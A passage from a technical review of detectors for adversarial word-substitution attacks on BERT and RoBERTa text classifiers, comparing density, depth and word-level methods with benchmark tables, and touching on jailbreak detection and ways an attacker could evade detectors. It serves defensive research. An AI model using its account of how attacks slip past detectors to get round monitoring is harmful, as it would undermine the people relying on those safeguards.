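Even the plain fit does far better than perplexity did on the same attacks. Ordinary PCA removes the directions with the least variance but raises the AUC by less than 0.01, so the tiny eigenvalues seem to account for only a small part of the plain fit's disadvantage on IMDB. The nonlinear transformation helps more, especially with the TPR, and MCD adds another 0.006 to 0.011 to the AUC.

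MCD's effect varies more on AG-News. It slightly lowered the AUC for TextFooler and PWWS with both classifiers, but raised the TPR against BAE from 77.8 to 89.3 percent when RoBERTa was the victim.

On Yelp, the plain fit performed much worse than RDE with BERT, but almost as well with RoBERTa. With BERT and TextFooler, its AUC was 0.665, compared with 0.964 for RDE, and the other three attacks gave similar gaps. With RoBERTa, the plain fit scored 0.963 and RDE scored 0.970. Yoo and colleagues did not run the ablations on Yelp, so it is unclear whether the compression or the robust covariance made the difference. An operator without attack examples to test on could easily have deployed the plain detector on the BERT classifier without noticing that it barely worked.

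RDE was weakest on the short sentences of SST-2. With BERT, its AUC was 0.877 for TextFooler, 0.866 for PWWS and 0.810 for BAE, and it caught 66.1, 54.3 and 48.0 percent of the attacks, respectively. Yoo and colleagues suggest sentence length as a possible reason. But when Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2023) reran RDE in *CASN* with BERT classifiers they had trained themselves, most of the difference between the datasets disappeared. Their AUCs for successful attacks ranged from 0.880 to 0.929 on IMDB and from 0.864 to 0.904 on SST-2. RDE's performance may depend as much on how the classifier was trained as on text length.

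When adversarial texts are rarer, F1 falls from 95.0 to 73.7 percent on IMDB. It falls further on AG-News, where TextFooler-adjusted succeeds about one time in twenty and RDE's F1 with BERT drops from 95.4 to 47.4 percent. RDE still detects 96.6 percent of the attacks there, but about seven in ten of the texts it flags are normal.

### Distance from the decision boundary

On IMDB, RDE does best against TextFooler-adjusted, the attack that stays closest to the original wording. This suggests that the score depends mainly on where a text lies relative to the classifier's decision boundary, rather than on how strange the wording is.

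Training a classifier tends to push the feature vectors of different classes apart, leaving a sparsely populated gap between them. The standard attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so the altered text usually ends up just across the boundary, in this gap. That puts it far from the centre of the class RDE compares it with, no matter how natural the substitutions are.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, found evidence for this explanation. For each adversarial text, they measured the difference between the classifier's probabilities for its two most likely labels. This difference was small on average for the texts RDE caught and larger for those it missed. They then let the attacks continue until the classifier gave the wrong label a probability of at least 90 percent. Judges' average rating of how well the meaning survived fell only from 3.96 to 3.90 out of 5 on SST-2. RDE's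 AUC against these more confident errors was between 0.726 and 0.852 on SST-2 and Yelp.

RDE is much weaker when the classifier is confidently wrong, but it still does better than random guessing. At a 10 percent FPR, with equal numbers of normal and adversarial texts, the F1 scores of 30.8 to 47.9 percent reported by Yin and colleagues correspond to catching about 20 to 35 percent of the attacks. Flagging a random tenth of the texts would catch 10 percent. Yin and colleagues describe RDE's results as worse than random guessing because the F1 scores were below 50 percent, but that comparison is too harsh.

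Failed attacks provide another test because they change the wording but not the predicted label. Bao and colleagues quantified the drop in detection that Yoo and colleagues had reported, with BERT as the victim model. Each cell shows RDE's AUC for successful attacks only, then its AUC with failed attacks included.

| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TextFooler-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.917 / 0.901 | 0.880 / 0.867 | 0.929 / 0.902 | 0.921 / 0.883 |
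| SST-2 | 0.904 / 0.885 | 0.896 / 0.855 | 0.864 / 0.841 | 0.880 / 0.771 |
| AG-News | 0.957 / 0.923 | 0.939 / 0.854 | 0.949 / 0.850 | 0.937 / 0.670 |

The AUC for a mixture of attacks is the weighted average of the AUCs for its parts, so one can estimate RDE's AUC on failed attempts alone. If TextFooler-adjusted succeeded as often as in the original benchmark (5 percent of the time on AG-News and 11 percent on IMDB), that AUC would be about 0.66 on AG-News and 0.88 on IMDB.

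The AG-News figure fits the idea that RDE detects a changed decision much more than changed wording. The IMDB figure fits it less well, because failed attacks there stand out almost as clearly as successful ones. A failed attack may still have moved the text far towards the decision boundary, and a long review has more words to swap than a news item. RDE could also be detecting some effect of the wording itself, and we can't tell from these averages which explanation is right.

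Bao and colleagues built their own detector, which uses a trained network to remove noise from a text's feature vectors and measures how far the vectors move. On AG-News, its AUC against TextFooler-adjusted was 0.958 with failed attacks included, compared with 0.670 for RDE. This suggests that the features contain more evidence of tampering than a Gaussian density can capture. The method is slow, taking about an hour for 3,000 texts on a data-centre GPU. It also transfers poorly, scoring 0.468 on the same AG-News test after training on IMDB features.

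### Ordinary mistakes

If RDE reacts to texts near the boundary, it should also flag some normal texts that the classifier gets wrong. In *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) used the RDE score to decide which texts a person should check for such errors. They ranked unaltered test texts from most to least normal and recorded the classifier's errors as they went down the ranking. The area under the resulting curve is small when the errors come last.

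With ELECTRA, another pre-trained language model, RDE did better than a ranking by the classifier's own confidence on ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic comments, with an area of 9.0 against 27.2. On newsgroup posts the two were almost equal, at 432 and 433. On Amazon reviews RDE did much worse, with 5,759 against 3,529. The areas are comparable only within a dataset. So the score can find ordinary mistakes on clean text, sometimes better than the classifier's confidence does, but not reliably.

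Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute the failures to ambiguity. When a dataset has many borderline texts, many training examples lie near the decision boundary, so the density there is not low. A text in that region is likely to be misclassified even though it is not unusual. Ambiguity may also help explain RDE's difficulties with SST-2, where a single sentence taken from a review can leave the reviewer's opinion unclear.

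Misclassified normal reviews may make up a good part of RDE's false alarms. BERT misclassifies 8.1 percent of normal IMDB reviews, and the benchmark keeps them in its normal sample. If RDE flagged all of them, they would account for about four fifths of the false alarms allowed at a 10 percent false-positive rate. Yoo and colleagues do not report how many of the false alarms were misclassified reviews. An operator may be glad to catch these errors, but a flagged review may be hard to classify rather than manipulated.

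Researchers also use RDE for language models that generate text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes it among the scores it compares with the models' false statements. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) says that density scores had until then performed notably poorly on generated text, although they were useful for text classification.

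### The relabelling objection

Better estimates of the mean and covariance would not remove an objection that applies even to perfect density models. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that a vector is only one way of writing down information about an input. An invertible function *f* can replace every vector *x* with *f*(*x*) without losing anything. An input that was abnormal before this relabelling should still be abnormal afterwards, so a sound detector with unlimited data should give the same answer in both cases. A density detector may not, because the density changes according to

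*p*(*f*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*) / |det *J*(*x*)|

where *J*(*x*) is the matrix of partial derivatives of *f*. The absolute value of its determinant measures how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. Stretching spreads the points out and lowers their density, while squeezing raises it.

For example, let *x* lie between 0 and 1 with density 2*x*, so that values near 1 are the most common. The density is 0.2 at *x* = 0.1 and 1.8 at *x* = 0.9, so a density detector would rank 0.1 as more suspicious. If we record *x*³ instead of *x*, the density is divided by the derivative, 3*x*², and becomes 2*x* / (3*x*²), or 2 / (3*x*). It is now 6.67 for the point that was at 0.1 and 0.74 for the point that was at 0.9, so the detector would rank the second point as more suspicious, even though the data are the same.

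Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some relabelling will produce any density ranking. Assuming a particular distribution does not help, because in two or more dimensions a relabelling can exchange the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Even if a class's features were perfectly Gaussian, this alone would not show that the points far from the mean are the abnormal ones.

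The classifier's last layer has to separate the classes with a linear rule, but this does not determine which coordinates to use for measuring density. With two classes, the predicted probabilities depend on only one weighted sum of the 768 features. Le Lan and Dinh's construction changes a single coordinate, and that coordinate can be one that does not affect this sum. Two classifiers could therefore assign every text the same label with the same confidence and still rank the texts by density in opposite orders.

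Hubert and colleagues show that MCD distances stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of the input, such as a rotation or a change of scale. The kernel PCA step in RDE lacks this property because its similarities depend on the ordinary distances between vectors. Multiplying one feature by ten could therefore change which texts RDE flags.

The objection does not apply in this form to token probabilities, because texts form a countable set of sequences and renaming the tokens leaves the probability of each sequence unchanged. However, Le Lan and Dinh note a related difficulty, which is that someone has to decide which inputs count as the same. For example, a tokeniser that merges upper and lower case assigns one probability to texts that another tokeniser would treat as different.

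Defenders of density detection accept that the choice of space matters. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that ranking by density gives the best possible AUC if the abnormal inputs are spread uniformly over the chosen space, which is the Neyman-Pearson lemma with constant *q*. The paper argues that learned features are a better space than raw pixels, and aims only to show that such detectors can be competitive.

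The uniformity assumption is clearly false for word substitutions, because the altered texts gather just beyond the classifier's decision boundary. RDE works on the benchmark because normal texts happen to be rare in that region. The theorem does not guarantee that this holds for other classifiers or attacks.

Le Lan and Dinh's preferred remedy is a ratio of two densities. Relabelling divides both by the same stretching factor, which cancels, but the detector then needs a stand-in for *q*. Relative Mahalanobis distance, one of the scores in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, applies this idea by subtracting a second distance fitted to a broad collection of texts. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) instead scores an input by how its log-likelihood changes with the density model's parameters. The stretching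 factor does not depend on those parameters, so it drops out of the derivative.

The choice of coordinates also affects detection in practice. On the same IMDB reviews and the same BERT classifier, replacing ordinary PCA with kernel PCA raised the TPR against PWWS from 77.9 to 86.9 percent. Kernel PCA discards information, so it is not a pure relabelling, but both versions are reasonable ways to prepare the features. On Yelp, the same Gaussian formula worked for RoBERTa but almost failed for BERT. A good result with one classifier is therefore weak evidence that the detector will work with another, and an operator would need to test it on each.

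### Access to the classifier

RDE requires the classifier's feature vectors and a sample of its training texts, which the organisation that trained the classifier has. A customer who uses the classifier through an interface that returns only labels or confidence scores has neither, and would have to rely on a detector that works without them, such as perplexity. The customer could fit RDE to a different classifier trained for the same task, but an alteration that barely moves a text across one classifier's decision boundary may leave it well inside the correct class of another.

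Scoring takes little extra computation for an operator with access, because the classifier already computes the feature vector. RDE adds a comparison with the 8,000 stored vectors and one distance calculation. Retraining the classifier changes the features, so the operator has to fit RDE again and choose a new threshold.

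## LAROUSSE and the test on nine attacks

RDE needs kernel PCA and a robust covariance estimate because a Gaussian is hard to fit to 768 features. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) introduces LAROUSSE, a detector that does not assume the features are Gaussian. Like RDE, it compares the victim's last feature vector with those of the training texts in the predicted class. But it scores how central the vector is among them, which requires no covariance matrix.

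### From density to depth

Statisticians call such a score a data depth. LAROUSSE uses halfspace-mass depth, which Chen, Ting and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Half-space mass*. A random flat cut divides the space in two, and some share of the training points lies on the same side as the new input *x*. The depth is the average of that share over all possible cuts:

*D*(*x*) = E[share of training points on *x*'s side of a random cut]

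A central input is usually on the side with most of the data, while an outlying input often shares its side with only a few points.

For example, suppose the training points lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line, and the cut is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 5. The table compares an input at 3 with an input at 6.

| Cut falls between | Training points left / right | Share on the side of 3 | Share on the side of 6 |
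|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 / 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 / 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 / 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 and 5 | 4 / 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average (depth) | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

An input at 600 would also score 0.5, because every cut leaves it on the right. In more dimensions, the score keeps falling with distance because the point looks central from fewer directions as it moves away.

The oldest data depth, which John Tukey proposed in 1975, takes the smallest share over all cuts instead of the average. It is 0 for every point outside the region that the training data enclose, so it cannot rank the outliers that matter most to a detector. Averaging avoids this and also makes the centre robust. Chen and colleagues prove that outliers cannot move the deepest point arbitrarily far unless they make up about half of the data. Halfspace-mass depth should therefore resist masking without a separate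 step like MCD.

However, depth can be higher where training points are sparser. If the training points lie at 1, 2, 8 and 9, an input at 5 falls in an empty gap but has a depth of 0.56, while an input at 1, where there is a training point, has a depth of 0.50. A Gaussian fitted to these points would also wrongly rank 5 above 1. Depth does not assume the Gaussian's bell shape, but it still ranks points outwards from a single centre, so it would work badly for a class made up of several separate clusters.

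Depth also gives less weight to narrow directions than Mahalanobis distance does. In the earlier example, where the cloud has standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 along two axes, a point 0.5 from the mean along the narrow axis is five standard deviations out. Projected onto a direction halfway between the axes, the same point is only half a standard deviation out, because most of the spread in that direction comes from the wide axis. Most random directions mix all 768 features in this way, so the nearly flat directions that made the plain Gaussian fit fragile have little effect on depth. This may be a large part of depth's advantage, but it would also cause depth to miss an attack that moved a text only along a narrow direction.

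### Ten thousand cuts

No one can average over every possible cut, so LAROUSSE samples them. For each class, it repeats these steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw 32 of the class's training vectors at random.
2. Choose a random direction and project the 32 vectors onto it, which gives 32 points on a line.
3. Place a cut at random in the middle half of their range.
4. Record the share of the 32 points on each side.

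To score a new text, LAROUSSE projects its feature vector onto each stored direction, looks up the share on the vector's side of the cut, and averages the 10,000 shares. It flags the text if the average is below a threshold.

Step 3 departs from the advice of Chen and colleagues, who recommend cuts across the whole range of the points or beyond it. In the five-point example, the middle half runs from 2 to 4. An input at 4 would score 0.5, the same as an input at 6, even though there is a training point at 4. Averaging over many directions should reduce this effect, and Colombo and colleagues say the approximation is not very sensitive to its settings. Someone still has to choose the number of cuts, the sample size, the range of the cuts and the threshold, although they describe LAROUSSE as free of hyperparameters.

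Preparing one class takes about 10,000 × 32 × 768, or 246 million, multiplications, and scoring a text takes 7.7 million. The Mahalanobis distance needs only about 0.6 million per text once the operator has inverted the covariance matrix, so depth takes less work to fit but more to score. Neither step takes much computation next to running BERT, which performs more than 80 million multiplications for a single token.

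### The STAKEOUT benchmark

Colombo and colleagues tested LAROUSSE on a benchmark of their own, STAKEOUT. It covers IMDB, AG-News and SST-2, with BERT and RoBERTa as victims, and adds five attacks to the four that Yoo and colleagues had used:

- DeepWordBug and TextBugger swap, delete or replace characters.
- Pruthi, named after its first author, imitates common typing errors and limits how many words it changes.
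- Kuleshov, also named after its first author, replaces words with neighbours in a space of word vectors and uses a language model to check the result.
- IGA replaces words by means of a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its most promising attempts.

The attacks averaged about 800 attempts per text. The test sets follow Scenario 1, so they leave out failed attacks. The researchers repeated each test with ten random seeds, which changed the choice of normal texts.

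One of the two rival detectors is GPT-2. The paper gives its score as the summed negative log-likelihood, which mostly measures length. The researchers may well have divided by length in practice, because GPT-2's average AUC on IMDB, 0.717, is close to what Yoo and colleagues found with perplexity, and a plain sum would probably have done worse on reviews that vary so much in length.

The other baseline is the Mahalanobis distance. The paper's formula for it uses the covariance matrix Σ instead of the correct inverse, Σ⁻¹, which RDE uses. As printed, the score would multiply by the variances instead of dividing by them, and so would treat deviations along the directions of greatest variance as the most suspicious. This is probably a misprint, since the paper elsewhere discusses the difficulty of inverting the matrix. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023),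 which compares similar scores on unfamiliar text, prints the formula correctly.

Colombo and colleagues attribute this rival to Yoo and colleagues but describe a plain fit with the ordinary mean and covariance, without the kernel PCA and MCD that distinguish RDE. On IMDB, the average AUC was 0.936 with the plain fit and 0.966 with depth, a gain of 0.030. RDE's two corrections had improved on the plain fit by 0.028 to 0.034 on the same dataset with BERT, though against four attacks instead of nine. STAKEOUT therefore doesn't show whether LAROUSSE is better than RDE.

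The table gives averages over datasets, attacks and seeds. FPR is the false positive rate when the detector catches 90 percent of the attacks. Logits are the scores, one per class, that the classifier converts into probabilities.

| Detector | BERT: AUC / FPR | RoBERTa: AUC / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.761 / 58.4% | 0.777 / 56.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.888 / 49.7% | 0.899 / 44.1% |
| Mahalanobis, logits | 0.901 / 32.3% | 0.900 / 31.9% |
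| Depth, last layer (LAROUSSE) | 0.920 / 32.1% | 0.934 / 29.0% |
| Depth, logits | 0.919 / 35.8% | 0.928 / 32.1% |

Depth clearly beats the Mahalanobis distance on the same layer. But when the Mahalanobis distance uses the logits, the difference in false-positive rate with BERT shrinks to 0.2 percentage points. On AG-News, Mahalanobis on the logits had a lower false-positive rate than LAROUSSE, 23.9 percent against 39.8 percent.

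IMDB and SST-2 have two classes, so the classifier outputs two logits, and the difference between them determines its confidence. Depth does as well with these two logits as with the full vector of 768 features. On IMDB, its FPR is 12.8 percent with logits and 14.5 percent with the full vector, and on SST-2 it is 42.4 and 42.8 percent. This fits the evidence from RDE that feature-based detectors mainly catch texts that have only just crossed the decision boundary.

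### False alarms at 90 percent detection

With BERT, LAROUSSE flags nearly a third of normal texts at 90 percent detection, despite an AUC of 0.92. The AUC can be high because a detector does well on easy attacks, whereas the FPR at 90 percent detection depends on the hard ones.

Suppose 80 percent of attacks look more suspicious than every normal text, and the other 20 percent look exactly like normal texts. The AUC is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. To reach 90 percent detection, the detector has to catch half of the attacks that look normal, which means also flagging half of the normal texts, a false positive rate (FPR) of 50 percent. The Mahalanobis distance on BERT's last layer has similar figures, with an AUC of 0.888 and an FPR of 49.7 percent. With RoBERTa, moving the Mahalanobis distance to the logits changed the AUC by 0.001 but the FPR by 12.2 points.

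If 100 of every 100,000 inputs are attacks, the LAROUSSE setting with the best average results would catch 90 of them and flag about 29,000 normal texts. An operator would need examples of attacks to choose the threshold that catches 90% of them, because normal texts alone can only be used to estimate the false positive rate.

The FPR also varies widely between tests. For LAROUSSE, its standard deviation is more than 20 points with either classifier. For the Kuleshov and Pruthi attacks on IMDB, it changed by more than 30 points depending on which normal texts the researchers drew. The same detector could therefore look usable or unusable depending on the test set.

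### Hard attacks

The next table gives AUC and FPR at 90 percent detection for each attack on BERT, averaged over the datasets. The depth figures probably come from the logits, since their average FPR of about 37 percent is closer to the overall logits result than to the last-layer result.

| Attack | Changes | Depth | Mahalanobis | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler-adjusted | Words | 0.969 / 7.9% | 0.923 / 27.3% | 0.692 / 70.3% |
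| TextFooler | Words | 0.933 / 18.3% | 0.898 / 34.9% | 0.802 / 48.6% |
| BAE | Words | 0.913 / 22.9% | 0.875 / 39.3% | 0.684 / 73.0% |
| PWWS | Words | 0.913 / 28.6% | 0.880 / 44.3% | 0.779 / 53.7% |
| TextBugger | Characters | 0.946 / 32.7% | 0.915 / 51.3% | 0.828 / 46.7% |
| Kuleshov | Words | 0.919 / 47.0% | 0.882 / 67.4% | 0.742 / 65.1% |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 0.916 / 48.8% | 0.886 / 60.0% | 0.855 / 38.8% |
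| IGA | Words | 0.901 / 60.9% | 0.878 / 72.0% | 0.808 / 53.5% |
| Pruthi | Characters | 0.858 / 68.9% | 0.846 / 67.0% | 0.677 / 74.2% |

All three detectors have their lowest AUC on Pruthi, which imitates typing errors, although the Mahalanobis distance has a higher FPR on IGA and Kuleshov than on Pruthi. IGA failed on IMDB, so its average seems to leave out the easiest dataset, which makes it look slightly harder to detect than it is. Depth has its lowest FPRs on the four attacks from the earlier benchmark, so results on that benchmark alone give too favourable a picture.

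Colombo and colleagues conclude that attacks on words are harder to detect than attacks on characters, but their averages for BERT show the opposite. Depth has a mean FPR of about 50 percent on the three character attacks and 31 percent on the six word attacks. They also conclude that attacks that succeed more often are easier to detect, but depth does best against TextFooler-adjusted, which rarely succeeds, and Kuleshov, one of the most successful attacks, is hard to detect with BERT.

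GPT-2 has the lowest FPR of the three on DeepWordBug and IGA, although its AUC is lower than the Mahalanobis distance's on both. It does not use the classifier, so it can detect a mangled word even when the feature vector looks normal. Colombo and colleagues therefore suggest combining different kinds of score, but they did not test a combination. Flagging every text that either detector flags would add false alarms. If two detectors each independently flagged 10 percent of normal texts, together they would flag 19 percent, so each would need a stricter threshold.

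### Using several layers

A detector could also combine scores from different layers of the classifier. Colombo and colleagues measured how far, on average, the feature vectors of normal texts would have to move to match the distribution of the altered texts. The distance was greater in later layers, but the best layer depended on the dataset.

Some of the same researchers had already tried this on text that is unfamiliar but not adversarial. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) averages a text's feature vectors over all layers, then computes a related depth. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* instead scores each layer separately. A second anomaly detector, trained only on normal texts, tests whether the series of scores is unusual. Across 186 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, the last layer was rarely the best. Combining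 the layers worked about as well as choosing the best layer with hindsight.

Research since then has moved towards chatbots and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives a strong reason for using several layers. In the early layers, jailbreak prompts lie close to openly malicious ones, but in deeper layers they move towards harmless ones, so a detector that uses only the last layer could miss them. The paper's method tracks how the rank of a prompt's nearest harmless neighbour changes from layer to layer, and flags patterns that are unusual for harmless prompts.

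Other recent detectors still use the Mahalanobis distance. *TrajGuard* (2026) computes it on eight selected layers while the chatbot writes its answer. Unlike LAROUSSE, it needs malicious examples as well as harmless ones, because it fits a separate Gaussian to each set. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies the distance to measurements of how strongly the chatbot's internal state points towards refusal, taken at several layers and token positions. It also cites a benchmark of seven kinds of misbehaviour by language models, on which the Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall.

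*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) still addresses altered words in classified text. It hides the most important words and measures how much the text's representation changes, without using depth or density.

### Non-differentiability

Colombo and colleagues also present LAROUSSE as harder to attack. Its score changes only when a feature vector crosses one of the 10,000 cuts, so its gradient is zero everywhere else. An attacker who uses the gradient to find which small change would raise the score fastest therefore learns nothing from it. The Mahalanobis distance and GPT-2 do provide useful gradients. *A Halfspace-Mass Depth-Based Method for Adversarial Attack Detection*, which applies the same depth to images, makes the same claim. Colombo and colleagues did not test the claim, leaving attacks on LAROUSSE itself to future work.

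A detector score that changes in flat steps offers less protection for text than for images, where gradient attacks are standard. Words are discrete, and text attacks such as TextFooler and PWWS search by trial and error. Such a search needs only outputs, and it could use the detector's output as well as the classifier's, even if the detector's score is flat between steps.

Even against gradient attacks, the protection is doubtful. The steps come from sampling a limited number of cuts, not from depth itself. In the five-point example, with cuts across the whole range, the exact depth falls steadily from 0.70 at 3 to 0.65 at 4 and 0.50 at 5. Chen and colleagues show that in one dimension, the exact depth for a continuous distribution is twice differentiable. An attacker who knows how LAROUSSE works could replace its steps with a smooth approximation and follow its slope.

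Defences against image attacks have failed in this way before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. The paper developed ways to get around each type of gradient problem.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which detects altered images by comparing a classifier's layers, tested its detector more thoroughly. It substituted smooth approximations where gradients might be unreliable, and separately tested the classifier with a gradient-free attack. When a gradient attack targeted the classifier and detector together, the detector's robust accuracy (the share of attacked inputs handled correctly) was only 21 to 23 percent at an FPR of 5 percent.

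## Word-level detectors on the same attacks

Perplexity, RDE and LAROUSSE each score a text as a whole. Word-level detectors instead look for the few words an attacker may have swapped. They replace or hide those words, run the classifier again, and flag the text if the output changes a lot.

A word-level detector comes closer to the test given by the Neyman-Pearson lemma for altered reviews, which compares a text with the originals an attacker could have started from, because it constructs one candidate original. It also relies on attackers keeping only alterations that change the label, so undoing the alteration should change the label back.

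*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced DISP, an early word-level detector that uses two BERT models. The first labels each token as altered or unaltered. The second hides each token labeled as altered and predicts a word vector for its position from the two tokens on either side. DISP then inserts the word whose vector is closest to the prediction and passes the repaired text to the classifier.

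The labelling model learns from altered texts, so the operator has to generate attacks first. Zhou and colleagues trained it on both misspellings and swapped words, and it was much better at finding misspellings. For inserted letters in SST-2 sentences, 97 percent of the tokens it labelled as altered were altered, and it found 89 percent of all altered tokens. For words swapped with close neighbours in a space of word vectors, the figures were 48 and 55 percent. On IMDB, both fell to about 20 percent. IMDB reviews are long, so they contain many more unaltered words that can look out of place.

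### Rare words and FGWS

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler method, FGWS, in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. It does not require training a detector. They had noticed that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When PWWS attacked a RoBERTa classifier on IMDB, the average log frequency of words in the training reviews fell from 6.9 (about 990 occurrences) for the original words to 4.4 (about 80) for the substitutes.

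The researchers also replaced randomly chosen words with random WordNet synonyms, and the average fell even further, from 7.6 to 3.4. The attack's search for damaging words therefore does not explain the first fall. Most synonyms of a common word are less common than the word itself.

FGWS tries to reverse the substitution:

1. Find every word whose frequency in the classifier's training data is below a threshold δ.
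2. For each of these words, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors. Substitute the most frequent candidate if it is more common than the word in the text.
3. Run the classifier on the original text *X* and the new text *X*′, and compare its confidence in *y*, the label it gave *X*.

It flags the text if

*f*(*X*)ᵧ − *f*(*X*′)ᵧ > γ

where γ sets the false positive rate.

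RoBERTa rated the sentence "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9 percent confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa rated the result negative with 56.3 percent confidence. FGWS happened to restore both original words, so confidence in "negative" fell to 0.1 percent. DISP left "odoriferous" alone and changed "impertinent" to "little", which still made the rating positive again.

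FGWS raises false alarms when a normal text contains rare words that matter to its meaning. One SST-2 sentence compared a film to a Tony Hawk skating video set to "jersey shore techno". FGWS replaced the skateboarder's name with "kevin pitch" and the music with "new sea music", and the predicted label changed from negative to positive. In a favourable IMDB review, it replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree" just before "recommend".

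FGWS can also miss an attack because the substitute is too common. One attack changed the label of an IMDB review by replacing "old" with "ancient" in a complaint about "the same old killings". "Ancient" occurs about 160 times in the training reviews, and FGWS left it in place.

Mozes and colleagues also tested stricter false positive rates than most later work. At rates of 1 and 5 percent, FGWS caught between 33.6 and 90.0 percent of the attacks on IMDB, depending on the attack and the rate. If one input in a thousand were adversarial, only about 8 percent of its alarms would be correct even in the best case these results allow, where it catches 90 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false positive rate.

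### FGWS beside RDE

Yoo and colleagues compared FGWS with RDE in 2022. They tuned FGWS's frequency threshold separately on held-out examples of each attack, which gave it an advantage because RDE used no attack examples. The table shows the true positive rates of FGWS and then RDE for attacks on BERT, at a 10 percent false positive rate.

| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TextFooler-adjusted |
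|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 84.6% / 96.6% | 88.2% / 87.8% | 62.1% / 93.8% | 72.6% / 98.8% |
| AG-News | 82.4% / 95.8% | 91.0% / 88.7% | 64.3% / 96.6% | 63.8% / 98.2% |
| SST-2 | 60.8% / 66.1% | 79.9% / 54.3% | 34.7% / 48.0% | too few attacks |

FGWS leads only on PWWS. Its lead is largest on the short sentences of SST-2, where RDE is weakest. PWWS has no similarity limit, so it can use words like "odoriferous" that rarely appear in film reviews. It also takes its synonyms from WordNet, where FGWS looks for replacements, so FGWS has a good chance of finding the original word.

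BAE substitutes words to which BERT assigns a high probability in the sentence, and these are often common words. In the example of the film that offers "many delights", BAE changed "many" to "enough", which is too common to fall below any reasonable frequency threshold. On IMDB, FGWS had an AUC of 0.709 against BAE, compared with 0.969 for RDE.

An AUC of 0.709 is surprisingly low for a detector that catches 62.1 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 10 percent. If the attacks it misses scored just like the normal texts it doesn't flag, the AUC would be about 0.76. Some of the missed attacks must therefore score as less suspicious than normal texts.

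A likely reason is that FGWS treats only falls in confidence as suspicious. Confidence has much more room to rise on an altered text near the decision boundary than on a normal text, where the classifier is often almost certain already. In one sentence altered by PWWS, FGWS missed the inserted words "deception" and "laborious" but replaced "unmistakable", which the attack had not changed, with "subtle". Confidence in the wrong label rose from 84.4 to 97.8 percent, giving a score of −0.134. A normal text that FGWS left unchanged would score 0 and rank as more suspicious.

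### Testing every word

Word frequency is only an indirect sign that a word matters to the classifier. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, measured the effect of each word directly with a method called WDR (word-level differential reaction). It replaces one word at a time with an "unknown" token and runs the classifier again. For each word it records

WDR = logit of the originally predicted class − highest logit of any other class

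A negative value means that the label changes when the word is missing.

One example is a review that calls a film "absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen". Removing "worst" reduces the difference between the logits from 6.89 to 3.43, but the review is still classified as negative because the rest of it is hostile too. An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", which made the label positive. In the altered review, the difference is −3.64 when "tough" is removed and −2.75 when "silly" is removed. Removing either word restores the original label, so the wrong label depends on both.

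WDR sorts these values and passes them to a set of small decision trees, which learn to distinguish altered texts from normal ones. Mosca and colleagues trained the trees on 3,000 IMDB reviews, half of them altered by PWWS, and tested them on other attacks, datasets and classifiers without retraining. Against BAE on IMDB, WDR had an F1 of 88.0 percent and FGWS had 65.6 percent.

WDR transferred badly to short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. It caught 82.2 percent of the reviews altered by BAE, but its F1 was only 68.5 percent. With equal numbers of normal and altered texts, these figures imply that it also flagged roughly half of the normal ones. In a short review, a single original word such as "dull" may decide the label, so removing it has much the same effect as removing an attacker's substitute.

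### Choosing the words to hide

Running the classifier once for every word is slow. Moon, Joty and Chi (2022), in *GradMask*, used gradients to decide which words to test. The gradient for a word shows how quickly the classifier's loss would change if the word's vector moved slightly. GradMask hides the words with the largest gradients behind a mask token and computes

score = (confidence before − confidence after)²

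where both confidences refer to the label the classifier gave the full text. Moon and colleagues square the change to penalise large shifts more heavily. Squaring does not affect the ranking of texts by the size of the change, however, so a threshold of 0.09 on the squared change is the same as 0.3 on the change itself.

In tests with RoBERTa on IMDB, GradMask flagged 8.9 percent of normal reviews when set to catch 95 percent of those altered by BAE, while FGWS flagged 94.1 percent. At the same detection rate on SST-2, GradMask flagged 61.7 percent. The number of words GradMask hid varied between one and three across tests, and an operator who has never seen the attack would have to guess that number.

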